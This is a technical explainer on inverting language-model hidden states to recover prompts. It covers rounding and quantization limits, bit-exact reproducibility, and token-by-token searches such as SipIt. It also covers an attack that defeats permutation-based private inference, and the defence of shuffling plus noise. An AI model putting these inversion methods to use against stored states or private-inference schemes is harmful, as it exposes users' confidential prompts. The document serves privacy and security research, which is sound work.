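If the difference $\delta$ pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, erasing one direction would typically shorten it by about 0.01%. Erasing half of them would still leave about 71% of its length. Even if only seven directions survived at full size, a typical difference would keep about 4% of its length. But Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 8.2 billion pairs of tokens, and with seven surviving directions the closest pair would probably be about 30 times closer than a typical one.

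Embedding differences aren't random. Training favors preserving differences that affect the model's predictions, but it may shrink those between tokens that the model treats alike, such as the numerals that remained close in *TIDE*. Projecting the differences between real token embeddings onto the poorly conditioned directions of early blocks would help show which differences these blocks shrink, but none of these papers reports this measurement.

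The distances between natural prompts suggest that severe shrinkage is uncommon for ordinary text. The normalized margins that von Strauss measured in Llama 3 models stayed roughly flat in the early and late blocks. They should have fallen sharply there if most of the differences between prompts lay along the directions those blocks shrink severely.

Jacobians can also miss collisions, because they describe only small changes. The function $x^2$ has slope 2 at 1 and slope $-2$ at $-1$, so it is easy to invert near either point, but it maps both to 1. Similarly, two tokens could have nearly the same state even if the Jacobian at each is well conditioned.

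## What do bfloat16 rounding and quantization do to recoverability?

Bfloat16 uses one of its 16 bits for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent gives the largest power of two no greater than the number, and the fraction specifies one of 128 evenly spaced values between that power and the next. Between 64 and 128, the values are 0.5 apart, so 100.3 rounds to 100.5. The rounding error in that range is at most 0.25, which is 0.39% ($2^{-8}$) of 64 and about half that percentage of a number near 128.

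This spacing can erase small updates to the residual stream. If an entry is 100 and an attention step adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100. The same update would change an entry near 1, where the spacing is 0.0078, by about 0.2.

Rounding a whole hidden state once gives a relative error below the 0.39% maximum, because few entries have an error that large. If an error is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, its typical size is the step divided by $\sqrt{12}$. For entries spread evenly between 1 and 2, that is 0.0023, and the typical size of the entries is 1.53. Dividing 0.0023 by 1.53 gives the error of about 0.15% mentioned earlier.

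The other common 16-bit format, *fp16*, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its values are spaced eight times more closely than bfloat16's, but it can't represent anything above 65,504. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16 and found that its activations exceeded this limit. At all three depths he recorded from the middle of the model onwards, every state consisted entirely of "not a number" markers, so all prompts collided. Bfloat16 avoids this failure because its range is as wide as that of 32-bit numbers.

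### How many prompts fit into one state

A bfloat16 state with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, consists of 65,536 bits, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 contributes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862$$

There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible last-token states, so some prompts must have exactly the same last-token state, however the model was trained. The uniqueness theorem holds despite this limit only because it assumes real numbers, which have infinitely many digits.

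| Format | Spacing between 64 and 128 | Longest prompts that could all have distinct last-token states |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0000076 | 7,724 tokens |
| fp16 | 0.0625 | 3,862 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | 3,862 tokens |
| 8-bit integers | depends on the scale | 1,931 tokens |
| 4-bit integers | depends on the scale | 965 tokens |

The practical limit is lower because a model doesn't use all bit patterns equally often. If the entries followed a bell curve, most would share a few exponents, and each entry would carry about 10.5 bits instead of 16. A random prompt would then use up the state's capacity at about 2,500 tokens.

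Natural text is much more predictable than random tokens. If each token adds about 3 bits given the text before it, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 22,000 tokens. However, a trained model may not use this capacity to keep the whole prompt.

With per-position states the limit disappears, because each further token adds another 65,536 bits. Attention can look up the earlier positions, so a model can work with prompts far longer than one state could hold. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, construct transformers that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for a bounded number of steps. They calculate that rounding activations and attention weights to bfloat16 would do no harm up to contexts of around $10^{38}$ tokens. They start from a design whose hidden states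 contain only $-1$, 0 and 1, values far enough apart that rounding is unlikely to confuse them. Earlier constructions relied on much smaller differences between values, and rounding can break them at short context lengths even in 32-bit numbers.

### Errors smaller than half the margin

For prompts short enough to fit, von Strauss's theorem guarantees that errors smaller than half the separation margin $m$ can't merge two states. To see why, suppose that rounding turns each state $F(s)$ into $\tilde F(s)$ and moves it by at most $r$. One way to get from $F(s)$ to $F(s')$ is to go through the two rounded states. This route can't be shorter than the direct one, so

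$$m \le \lVert F(s) - F(s') \rVert \le r + \lVert \tilde F(s) - \tilde F(s') \rVert + r$$

The rounded states are therefore at least $m - 2r$ apart. If $r$ is less than half the margin, this bound is positive, so every prompt keeps its own state. Similarly, if noise moves a state by less than $m/2$, comparing the noisy copy with the clean states still identifies the right one, because the copy is less than $m/2$ from it and more than $m/2$ from all the others.

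A single rounding to bfloat16 moves a state by at most 0.39% of its length, so it can't merge two states of similar length that are more than about 0.8% of that length apart.

Quantization to evenly spaced values with step $\delta$ moves each entry by at most $\delta/2$, and so moves a state with $d$ entries by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. From this von Strauss derives a safety condition:

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

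With 4,096 entries, the step has to be smaller than 1/64 of the margin. He also writes that collisions begin at the bit-width where this condition fails, but that doesn't follow. For example, 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart, but with a step of 1 they round to 0 and 1 and remain distinct.

### Why random errors do much less harm

The worst case occurs only if every entry happens to have the largest possible error and the combined error points directly at another prompt's state. With 4,096 entries, this error moves a state $32\delta$ towards the other one. A typical error is about $18\delta$ long, but only about $0.3\delta$ of it lies along the line to any particular other state. This component is about 110 times smaller than in the worst case, a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ times the square root of the dimension.

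Suppose a random error is equally likely to point in any direction, and every other token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary has a state exactly one margin away from the right one. An error nine times as long as half the margin would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of making a wrong token nearest. If the candidates were instead all $10^{51}$ ten-token prompts, the error could be four times as long as half the margin with the chance of a mistake still below one in a million.

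The same kind of cancellation limits the error that builds up while the model computes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the rounding error of a sum of $d$ products grows like $d$ if all the individual errors have the same sign, but only like $\sqrt{d}$ if the signs are random. For the 2,048 entries of TinyLlama's states, the total error is about 2,000 times an individual error in the first case and about 45 times in the second.

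Actual rounding errors favour some directions. Khatri compared runs of the same model and found that the numerical differences were largest along the directions in which the states vary most. Over the 50 strongest directions, the rankings by numerical difference and by variation in the states had a median correlation of 0.88. If an error fell entirely within 20 directions, about 22% of its length would typically lie along any one of them, compared with 1.6% if it were spread over all 4,096. Two prompts whose states differ mainly in those 20 directions would have much less protection than the square-root argument suggests.

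### Rounding that an inverter can reproduce

Rounding acts as noise only if the person inverting the states can't reproduce it. For example, if two states are the single numbers 1.003 and 1.005, bfloat16 rounds them to 1 and 1.0078. Each moves by more than half the distance between them, so the half-margin theorem doesn't guarantee recovery, but they remain distinct. Someone who runs both candidate prompts with the same rounding gets the same two values and can match the stored copy with no tolerance, so only an exact collision could prevent recovery.

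Reproducing the rounding requires adding numbers in the same order. Bfloat16 can't represent 257, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep their running sums in 32 bits, where such differences are tiny. But when the GPU rounds the sum to bfloat16, a tiny difference can change the result to a neighbouring value, and later layers spread the change to other entries.

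The order of addition is normally fixed by the hardware and software, as Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed. He ran the same inputs repeatedly and got bit-identical results whenever he held these conditions fixed:

- the GPU model;
- the software versions;
- the quantization format and the low-level program, or *kernel*, that handles it;
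- the way the system splits matrices across GPUs;
- the batch size, which is the number of prompts that the system processes together.

Two cards of the same model gave identical results, and the content of the other prompts in the batch made no difference. Batch size also stopped affecting the results once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, at least during prompt processing. Cankaya found true randomness only in some kernels for integer-quantized models, where parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

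Cankaya wants auditors to be able to check what an AI developer's hardware has computed, but the result helps an attacker trying to invert representations just as much. An attacker who knows the software and the GPU model but not the batch size could try the plausible batch sizes. The attacker may not even need the GPU, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the intermediate results on several Nvidia GPUs. He tested it on a full pass through Qwen 3 4B. It would probably be very slow at testing hundreds of candidates for every token, but it could confirm a finished guess.

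Making models more reproducible would also remove some of this noise. *Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which reportedly reduces matrix multiplication speed by about 20%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that give bit-identical results across GPU generations. If a service used these kernels, an attacker would no longer need to match its hardware or guess the batch size.

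### How much two runs differ

If the inverter's setup differs from the one that produced the states, the two setups' rounding errors differ too. The table gives the resulting difference as a percentage of the state vector's length. Khatri's figures are medians for the last prompt token across several layers, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Du and colleagues' figures are for the final token of each of 50 maths prompts.

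| What changes | Model | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | Khatri |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | Khatri |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | Khatri |
| Batch size, in fp16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17% | Khatri |
| Batch size, in 32-bit | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | Khatri |
| bfloat16 to fp16 | TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1% | Du and colleagues |
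| bfloat16 to fp16 | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2% | Du and colleagues |
| Major update of the kernel library | several | 1–5% | Cankaya |

A difference of 1.3% is about nine times the error from rounding a finished state once, because the model also rounds at every step. Differences in fp16 are about eight times smaller than in bfloat16, as expected from its three extra fraction bits. In 32-bit precision, the Llama and Qwen states were identical to the last bit for nearly every prompt, and Gemma's differed by about 0.00005%.

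Khatri notes that switching Gemma from 32-bit to bfloat16 moved its states by 0.44%, and that changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved them slightly further. This is partly because the batch-size comparison involves two rounded runs and the precision comparison only one. If the errors of the two rounded runs were independent, the batch-size difference would be about 1.4 times the precision difference. The actual ratio is 1.1, which suggests that the two runs share some of their rounding error.

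These errors barely grow as they pass through the model. Khatri found a median growth of 1% per block, and the deeper states he recorded were only about 1.6 times as noisy as those after the third block. Inverting the model by running candidate prompts forward therefore involves a mismatch of a percent or two at any depth. Running the blocks backwards instead can magnify that mismatch enormously, because the early and late blocks are poorly conditioned.

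Whether a mismatch of one or two percent matters depends on how close the rival states are. In the small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained, 99% of prompts were at least a fifth of the average length away from their nearest neighbour. A mismatch under half that distance, or 10% of the average length, is guaranteed to be harmless, so 1.3% would be safe for those prompts. The guarantee may fail for Llama's closest pairs. In TinyLlama, switching between the two 16-bit formats moved the final states by a distance of about 1, while the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.6 to 1.3 apart. The comparison is rough because these are different models, and a mismatch in a random direction would still be unlikely to cause a mistake.

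Khatri also compared each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in two runs. The lists overlapped by about 95% in bfloat16 and 99% in fp16, so rounding does reorder prompts that are almost equally close. None of these studies reports a more direct test of recoverability, which would check whether each state from one run is nearest to the state of the same prompt in the other run.

An attacker with several copies of a state could reduce the noise by averaging them. In Khatri's measurements, the states from batch sizes 4 and 16 were about as far apart as those from batch sizes 4 and 8, so the differences behave like independent random draws and don't drift in one direction as the batch grows. If the errors are independent, averaging four copies would halve the noise.

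Small numerical differences can have a much larger effect during text generation. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding can determine which is chosen, and from then on the two runs process different text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size made the outputs diverge within the first 20 generated tokens for 25% of prompts. This doesn't hide the text from an inverter, because each run's states represent the tokens that run produced. However, an auditor can't check stored states by rerunning the prompt and letting the model generate a new answer, and has to feed it the original answer instead.

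### Quantizing the states

Systems that store or send hidden states may quantize them to save space. Von Strauss tested whether this causes collisions, using the last-token states of his 512-token prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He rounded every entry to one of about 256 levels (8 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). He found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

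The number of pairs doesn't determine how many prompts were affected. If all the pairs come from one layer, 60 prompts sharing a single state would be enough to produce 1,713 pairs, but so would 3,426 prompts that collide in separate pairs. The counting limit can't be the cause in either case, since it allows distinct 4-bit states for prompts of up to 965 tokens.

A likelier cause is how Von Strauss chose the levels. At each layer he spaced them evenly across a range set by the largest entry in any state, and language models tend to have a few entries that are far larger than the rest. Suppose the largest entry is 50 and most are around 0.5. With 4 bits the step is about 6.7, so every entry smaller than 3.3 becomes zero and only the few large ones still distinguish the prompts. With 8 bits the step is about 0.39, so an entry of 0.5 is stored with an error of at most 0.2. Von Strauss acknowledges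 that outliers may make the step too large and that a separate scale for each entry could reduce the distortion. His 4-bit collisions are therefore evidence about one simple quantizer, and a better one with the same number of bits might produce far fewer.

He argues that his safety condition explains where collisions appear. For this model, the condition at 8 bits requires the largest entry to be less than about twice the margin, and at 4 bits, less than about an eighth of the margin. Using margins from his measurements, he finds that the 8-bit condition is consistent with the absence of collisions at every layer, and that the 4-bit condition is violated in the deeper layers where collisions occurred.

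But the margins he measured can't justify that conclusion, because they are his 1% figures and the condition depends on the true minimum. For other prompts in the base version of the model, Nikolaou and colleagues found minimum distances of 0.001 at the first layer and 0.129 at the middle one. With those distances, the 8-bit condition would hold only if no entry in any state exceeded about 0.002 at the first layer or 0.26 at the middle one. That is implausible for a model with large outliers, so the condition probably fails at 8 bits as well.

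The absence of collisions at 8 bits has a simpler explanation. Two states collide only if all 4,096 of their entries round to the same levels. Suppose two states are a distance $D$ apart, with the difference spread over all entries, and the entries themselves are spread over many levels. The chance that every entry rounds the same way is then roughly

$$e^{-51D/\delta}$$

A step as large as $D$ is 64 times what the safety condition allows, but the chance of a collision is still below $10^{-22}$. Collisions become likely only when the step is around 50 times the distance. The estimate is unreliable when most entries are much smaller than the step, because those entries then all round to zero. This probably happens in the 4-bit case.

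### Quantizing the weights

Developers more often quantize a model's weights to reduce its memory use. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated their search for close pairs on three models with weights quantized to 8-bit integers (INT8) and to a 4-bit floating-point format (FP4). They found no collisions, and the smallest distance between last-layer states increased in every case.

| Model | Unquantized | INT8 weights | FP4 weights |
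|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They write that quantization more than doubles the minimum distance. This is true for all three models with 8-bit weights, but only for Phi with 4-bit weights. Llama's unquantized minimum distance is also uncertain by a factor of about two.

These results don't conflict with von Strauss's collisions. Rounding the states maps many possible vectors to the same few values, but rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose states can still take finely spaced values. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 0.98 and quantization changes that weight to 1, the outputs for inputs 3 and 3.1 change from 2.94 and 3.038 to 3 and 3.1, which are just as easy to tell apart.

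Weight quantization can still destroy information in special cases. A weight of 0.04 might round to zero, and if it were the only path for some part of the input, that part would be lost. But in a matrix with thousands of weights per row, other weights almost always carry some of the same content. Quantizing the embedding table could also make two nearly equal token embeddings identical, although many quantization tools do not quantize that table.

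It is less clear why the distances increased. The quantized models may produce longer vectors, which would increase the raw distances. Added numerical error could also explain the increase. The closest pairs inspected in the unquantized Llama and Mistral were pieces of Python code that differed only in trailing newlines. Some 8-bit methods also round the activations inside each layer, which would give two such prompts slightly different errors and push their states apart. The larger distances in the table therefore don't necessarily mean that the quantized models represent the difference between the prompts more clearly.

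The source of the extra distance doesn't matter to someone who inverts states using the same quantized model, and Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt they tried from FP4 models. Using the original model to recover prompts from a quantized model's states would be much harder. Du and colleagues estimate that rounding the inputs and weights of every linear layer in TinyLlama to 8-bit floating point would move its final states by about 45% of their length compared with bfloat16. This estimate is uncertain, because the same formula gave a difference of only 0.4% between bfloat16 and fp16, and they measured 1.1%. But a mismatch anywhere near 45% would be far larger than half the distance between the states of most neighbouring prompts in the GPT-2 model von Strauss studied.

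## How does token-by-token search recover a prompt, and where does it fail?

SipIt, the token-by-token search from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt by running the model only forwards and checking each guessed token against the observed hidden state at that position. This avoids running the model's blocks backwards, which can turn a small rounding mismatch into a very large one. SipIt needs the hidden state at every position in one layer and the model's weights up to that layer, so it can't recover a prompt from the last token's hidden state alone.

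### A search with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, with values 1, 2 and 4. Each hidden state is a single number equal to the token's value plus 0.3 times the previous token's value. The second term stands in for attention. The prompt "c a" then has the states 4 and 2.2. An attacker holds noisy copies, 4.1 and 2.3, and accepts any candidate token whose state is within 0.2 of the noisy copy.

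At the first position, the three tokens give 1, 2 and 4, so only c matches. After c, they give 2.2, 3.2 and 5.2, so only a matches, and the attacker has recovered the prompt. The closest candidates are 1 apart at both positions, so at most one token can match if the tolerance is below 0.5. The tolerance must also be at least as large as the noise, or the right token will fail the check.

Token-by-token search takes at most as many trials as the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that is about a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. Each trial is a pass through the model, and passes take longer as the prompt grows unless the attacker stores the keys and values of the tokens already recovered.

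### Choosing which token to try next

If the search tries tokens in random order, it checks half the vocabulary on average before it finds the right one. SipIt shortens this by placing a continuous vector at the unknown position in place of a token embedding. It computes how the vector should change to bring the model's state closer to the observed one, moves the vector a step in that direction, and tries the token with the nearest embedding. If that token fails the check, SipIt rules it out and takes another step. The search continues until a token matches, so with exact states, a poor direction slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer.

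*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar search a few months earlier. It tries candidate tokens in order of the probability a language model assigns to each one coming next. This reduced the average number of trials to about 100 per position, and storing keys and values made the search about 20 times faster again. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes. The search should be slower for text that a language model can't predict, such as a random password, whereas the order in which SipIt tries candidates doesn't depend on how predictable the text is.

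The published algorithm for this earlier method stops at the first candidate token within its tolerance, and scans the whole vocabulary only if none qualifies. Nikolaou and colleagues incorrectly write that it must score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token.

### Recovery rates

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The same search with candidate tokens tried in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds on average. At the random search's speed, 28 seconds is enough for about 180 trials per token, and SipIt must have needed fewer because it also spends time computing gradients. SipIt's times had a standard deviation of 36 seconds, so a minority of prompts probably took much longer than the average.

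Thomas and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using six layers of each model. They recovered every prompt from Gemma-2-2B at all six layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. They accepted matches within a tolerance because they expected small numerical differences between runs to prevent exact matches.

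The search still worked when the entries within each state and the order of the positions were both shuffled, as in some private-computation schemes. The attacker sorts the entries of each candidate's state and of the observed states before comparing them, and tries each candidate against all the observed states not yet matched. This recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts, depending on the model and layer.

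Shuffling and noise together were a much more effective defence. When Thomas and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to Gemma's input embeddings, the overlap between recovered and original text fell from 1.00 to 0.93 without shuffling, but to 0.07 with it. Gemma's benchmark performance didn't suffer. Sorting discards which entry is which, so it probably leaves much smaller distances between candidates, which a little noise can erase. With ten times as much noise and no shuffling, the overlap was still 0.91, although the model was almost useless. These scores are from the most vulnerable of the six layers, so recovery from the others may have been worse.

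### Was the quantized test a test of noise?

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SipIt on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights quantized to FP4. They recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and present this as evidence that the search tolerates noise. The result supports that claim only if the observed states came from the quantized model and the candidate states from the original, because rounding shared by both sets of states adds no noise to the comparison.

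The paper doesn't specify which weights produced the candidate states, but the number of trials suggests that they were the same quantized ones. SipIt tried about 0.19% of the vocabulary per token in quantized Mistral and 0.21% in quantized Llama, compared with 0.21% and 0.22% in a separate test without quantization. A large mismatch between the two sets of weights should have pulled the continuous vector away from the right embedding and made the search longer. The experiment therefore probably shows that someone who has the quantized model can recover prompts from it.

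Thomas and colleagues' test on quantized Gemma leaves the same question open. The overlap with the original text was 0.89 at 8 bits and 0.88 at 4 bits. If the attacker had used the 16-bit model to invert the quantized states, the overlap should have been much lower at 4 bits than at 8, so the attacker probably had the quantized weights here too. It is unclear why the overlap was below 1.

### Optimizing first and choosing a token at the end

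Unlike SipIt, the method of Słowikowski and Majewski doesn't try any real tokens until it has finished adjusting its continuous vector. If none of the nearby tokens it then checks matches, it chooses the nearest one anyway. They compared two settings of this method with SipIt on the same 100 ten-token GPT-2 prompts:

| Method | Tokens it can check per position | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
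|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, then a check | 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 |
| 2,000 steps, then a check | 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 |
| SipIt | the whole vocabulary | 100% | 0.65 |

SipIt was 27 to 47 times faster because it can stop as soon as it reaches the right token, even if the continuous vector is still some distance from that token's embedding. It was also more accurate, partly because it never has to accept a token that fails the check.

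Common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, topped Słowikowski and Majewski's list of wrongly recovered tokens. Of 542 failures, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, as most words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. The researchers argue that the embeddings of common function words are crowded together, so a small error in the continuous vector makes another token the nearest. They suggest that rare strings such as random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary language.

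The explanation is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Common tokens would top a list of failures even if every token were equally hard to recover, because they occur most often. About 149 of the 450 prompts contained an error, so about 393 of the 542 failures came after another error in the same prompt. Many of those tokens might have been easy to recover after the correct prefix. A better test would compare the failure rates of common and rare tokens after a correct prefix.

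### Flat regions

Słowikowski and Majewski found positions where the continuous vector fitted the observed state well but the method still chose the wrong token. They attribute this to flat regions, where large changes to the vector hardly change the model's state.

The matrix in the earlier example multiplies the second of two numbers by 0.001, so an error of 1 in that number gives a mean squared error of only 0.0000005 in the output. Słowikowski and Majewski stop adjusting when the mean squared error falls below 0.0001, so their search could end with the second number still far from its true value. The embedding nearest to the result might then belong to another token.

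Taking more steps reduces the error only slowly. With ordinary gradient descent, a step size that corrects the first number in one step removes only a millionth of the second number's error per step, so halving that error takes about 700,000 steps. Słowikowski and Majewski use Adam, which adapts the step size for each entry. Adapting it would fix the example, but it helps less when a flat direction involves many entries at once.

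Two tokens can have clearly different hidden states even in a flat region, because real tokens usually differ in many directions. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiment, the error left after choosing a token shows that a forward check could distinguish right tokens from wrong ones. The sum of squared errors along each prompt stayed around $10^{-11}$ for prompts recovered exactly, but ended roughly ten orders of magnitude higher for prompts with a mistake. So the method failed because it didn't find the right token, not because of near-collisions.

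Nikolaou and colleagues also suspect that natural text produces flatter regions than random text. SipIt took an average of 146 seconds to recover a 100-token prompt from GPT-2's training data, 129 seconds for one from Wikipedia and 107 seconds for one made of random tokens. The times varied so much within each group of 50 prompts that the gap between Wikipedia and random tokens could be due to chance.

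### How one wrong token affects the rest

Each later hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so a mistake changes all the comparisons that follow. In the three-token example, if the attacker wrongly chooses b at the first position, the candidates for the second position give 1.6, 2.6 and 4.6, while the observed state is 2.3. None is within 0.2 of the observed state, not even the candidate for the right token, a. If the attacker takes the nearest candidate anyway, which is b, the second token is wrong too.

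In a real model, the right token can still be the nearest after an earlier mistake, because the residual path carries its embedding directly to the state at its own position. Słowikowski and Majewski's failed prompts had an average of about 3.6 wrong tokens out of ten. If the first mistake were equally likely at every position and made every later token wrong, the average would be 5.5. But later positions were harder to optimize, so first mistakes may have come late, which would also lower the average.

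The failed match at the second position shows the attacker that something went wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski propose watching the remaining error for a sudden jump, which marks the first wrong token even when the original text is unknown. They write that SipIt loses this signal because it checks tokens during the search. But SipIt also computes the distance between each candidate's state and the observed one, so it could record the same error. If no token in the vocabulary matches, either the tolerance is too small or the prefix is wrong.

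Noise would make the jump less obvious. The correct prompts had such tiny errors because the observed and candidate states came from the same full-precision computation. Khatri measured a mismatch of about 1% between bfloat16 runs, and at that level even the right token would have a squared error of about 0.01% of the state's squared length.

An attacker who notices a jump can go back and try another token at the previous position. Pal, Choi and colleagues warn in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially if several tokens match at each step. Two matches at each of 50 positions would give about $10^{15}$ prompts. That figure assumes every wrong prefix keeps producing matches. If most wrong prefixes stop matching after a token or two, the attacker can discard them early and keep only a few alternatives at any time.

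Backtracking can't help the search distinguish tokens that have exactly the same embedding, but a wrong choice among them doesn't affect later positions. Three special tokens in the original Llama 3 8B appear to share an embedding in this way.

### What tolerance to use when the noise is unknown

A tolerance is safe if it is larger than the noise and smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates, but an attacker usually knows neither limit. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when no token matches, or setting it from hidden states of known texts. Thomas and colleagues tune theirs on 50 known prompts, and choose the nearest token in the vocabulary when none falls within the tolerance.

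With this fallback, setting the tolerance too low mainly slows the search. A full scan of Llama's vocabulary tests about 1,300 times as many candidates as the usual 100, so a two-minute search would take nearly two days at the same pace. If the tolerance is too high, the search can accept a wrong token before it reaches the right one. In the three-token example, a search in alphabetical order with a tolerance of 2.5 accepts b at the first position and never tries c.

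In most of the rare errors that Thomas and colleagues examined, the language model ranked a wrong token ahead of the right one. These errors tended to occur around newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The right token usually had a smaller distance, so a full scan would have found it.

The tolerance also has to vary by layer. For Llama, the best tolerance rose from 0.6 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 26, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all 4,096 entries. Thomas and colleagues suggest that noise spreads as it passes through the model. Khatri found that the noise barely grows relative to the length of the state, so much of the increase probably comes from the states getting longer.

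The exact tolerance seems to matter less. At layer 16 of Llama, the best tolerance was 29 for ordinary states and 7.4 when the positions were shuffled, and the search recovered essentially every prompt in both cases. But tuning on known prompts accounts only for the noise in the attacker's own setup. The tuned tolerance may be too small if the stored states come from different hardware or someone has compressed them or added noise.

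When random noise is strong, no fixed tolerance works, even if the right candidate is still the nearest. Suppose a state has 4,096 entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a wrong candidate lies 10 away from the right one. The noisy state is then typically about 64 from the right candidate and 64.8 from the wrong one. The length of the noise varies by about 0.7 between states, so a cut-off can't reliably separate the two candidates. This variation largely cancels if we compare both distances for the same noisy state. The wrong candidate is nearer only if the component of the noise toward it exceeds 5, which happens with probability about 3 in 10 million.

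Bell extends this comparison to the whole vocabulary. Let $m$ be the distance from the right candidate to its closest rival, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The chance that any of the other tokens in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ is nearer is at most about

$$|V|\,e^{-m^2/8}$$

For Llama's vocabulary, this drops below 1, and so becomes informative, once $m$ exceeds 9.7. An $m$ of about 13 is enough to recover all the tokens of a 50-token prompt with 99% probability, and about 14 is enough for 5,000 tokens.

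By this estimate, choosing the nearest candidate should cope well with ordinary rounding. With Khatri's 1.3% mismatch for Llama in bfloat16, rival candidates would need to be only about 0.26% of the state's length apart if the error were spread evenly over all directions. The half-distance guarantee, which holds for any direction of error, requires 2.6%. Rounding errors are not spread evenly, so the distance needed is probably between the two.

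An attacker who has states from several layers can tolerate more noise. If the noise is independent across layers, the values of $m^2$ add, so four layers with $m = 5$ each are as good as one layer with $m = 10$.

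## What can be recovered from noisy hidden states by regularized or trained inversion?

Token-by-token search requires the model's weights and a hidden state for every position. An attacker without these can still estimate the prompt by training a second model to turn states into text. With the weights, an attacker can instead run the layers backwards using *regularized inversion*, which limits how far noise can distort the answer. Both approaches use an assumption about which inputs are likely to fill in what the noise has destroyed.

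### Limiting the damage from noise

For small changes in its input, a layer acts like its Jacobian $J$. If $x$ is the change in the input and $e$ is noise, the attacker sees $y = Jx + e$. Plain inversion looks for the $x$ that gives exactly $y$. *Tikhonov regularization* instead chooses the $x$ that minimizes

$$\lVert Jx - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly $x$ explains the output. The second penalizes large answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Along the special directions of $J$, the problem splits into a separate one for each component. For a component with singular value $s$, the quantity to minimize is $(sx - y)^2 + \lambda x^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\hat{x} = sy/(s^2+\lambda)$. Since $y = sx + e$, the estimate is

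$$\hat{x} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}\,x + \frac{s}{s^2+\lambda}\,e$$

Suppose the singular values are 1 and 0.01, the noise in each component is 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first component keeps $1/1.01$, or 99%, of its true value. The second keeps $0.0001/0.0101$, or about 1%. The noise adds about 0.01 to each estimate, whereas plain inversion would magnify the noise in the second component a hundredfold, to 1.

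If the true input is (1, 1), the noisy output is (1.01, 0.02). Plain inversion returns (1.01, 2) and Tikhonov regularization returns about (1, 0.02). The second number is off by about 1 either way. Regularization keeps the noise out of the answer, but it replaces the lost number with a value near zero because the penalty favours small answers.

*Truncated singular value decomposition* instead inverts every component whose singular value is above a cut-off and sets the others to zero. With a cut-off of 0.1, it returns (1.01, 0) in the example. Tikhonov regularization shrinks components gradually as the singular value $s$ falls, and keeps exactly half of a component when $s = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which is also 0.1 here. Truncation doesn't shrink the components it keeps, but it discards a component just below the cut-off even though the output still contains some evidence about it.

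### The penalty as a guess about the input

The penalty has a natural interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that, before seeing the output, we expect each component of the input to follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. This expectation is called a *prior*. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable input minimizes

$$\frac{\lVert Jx - y \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\tau^2}$$

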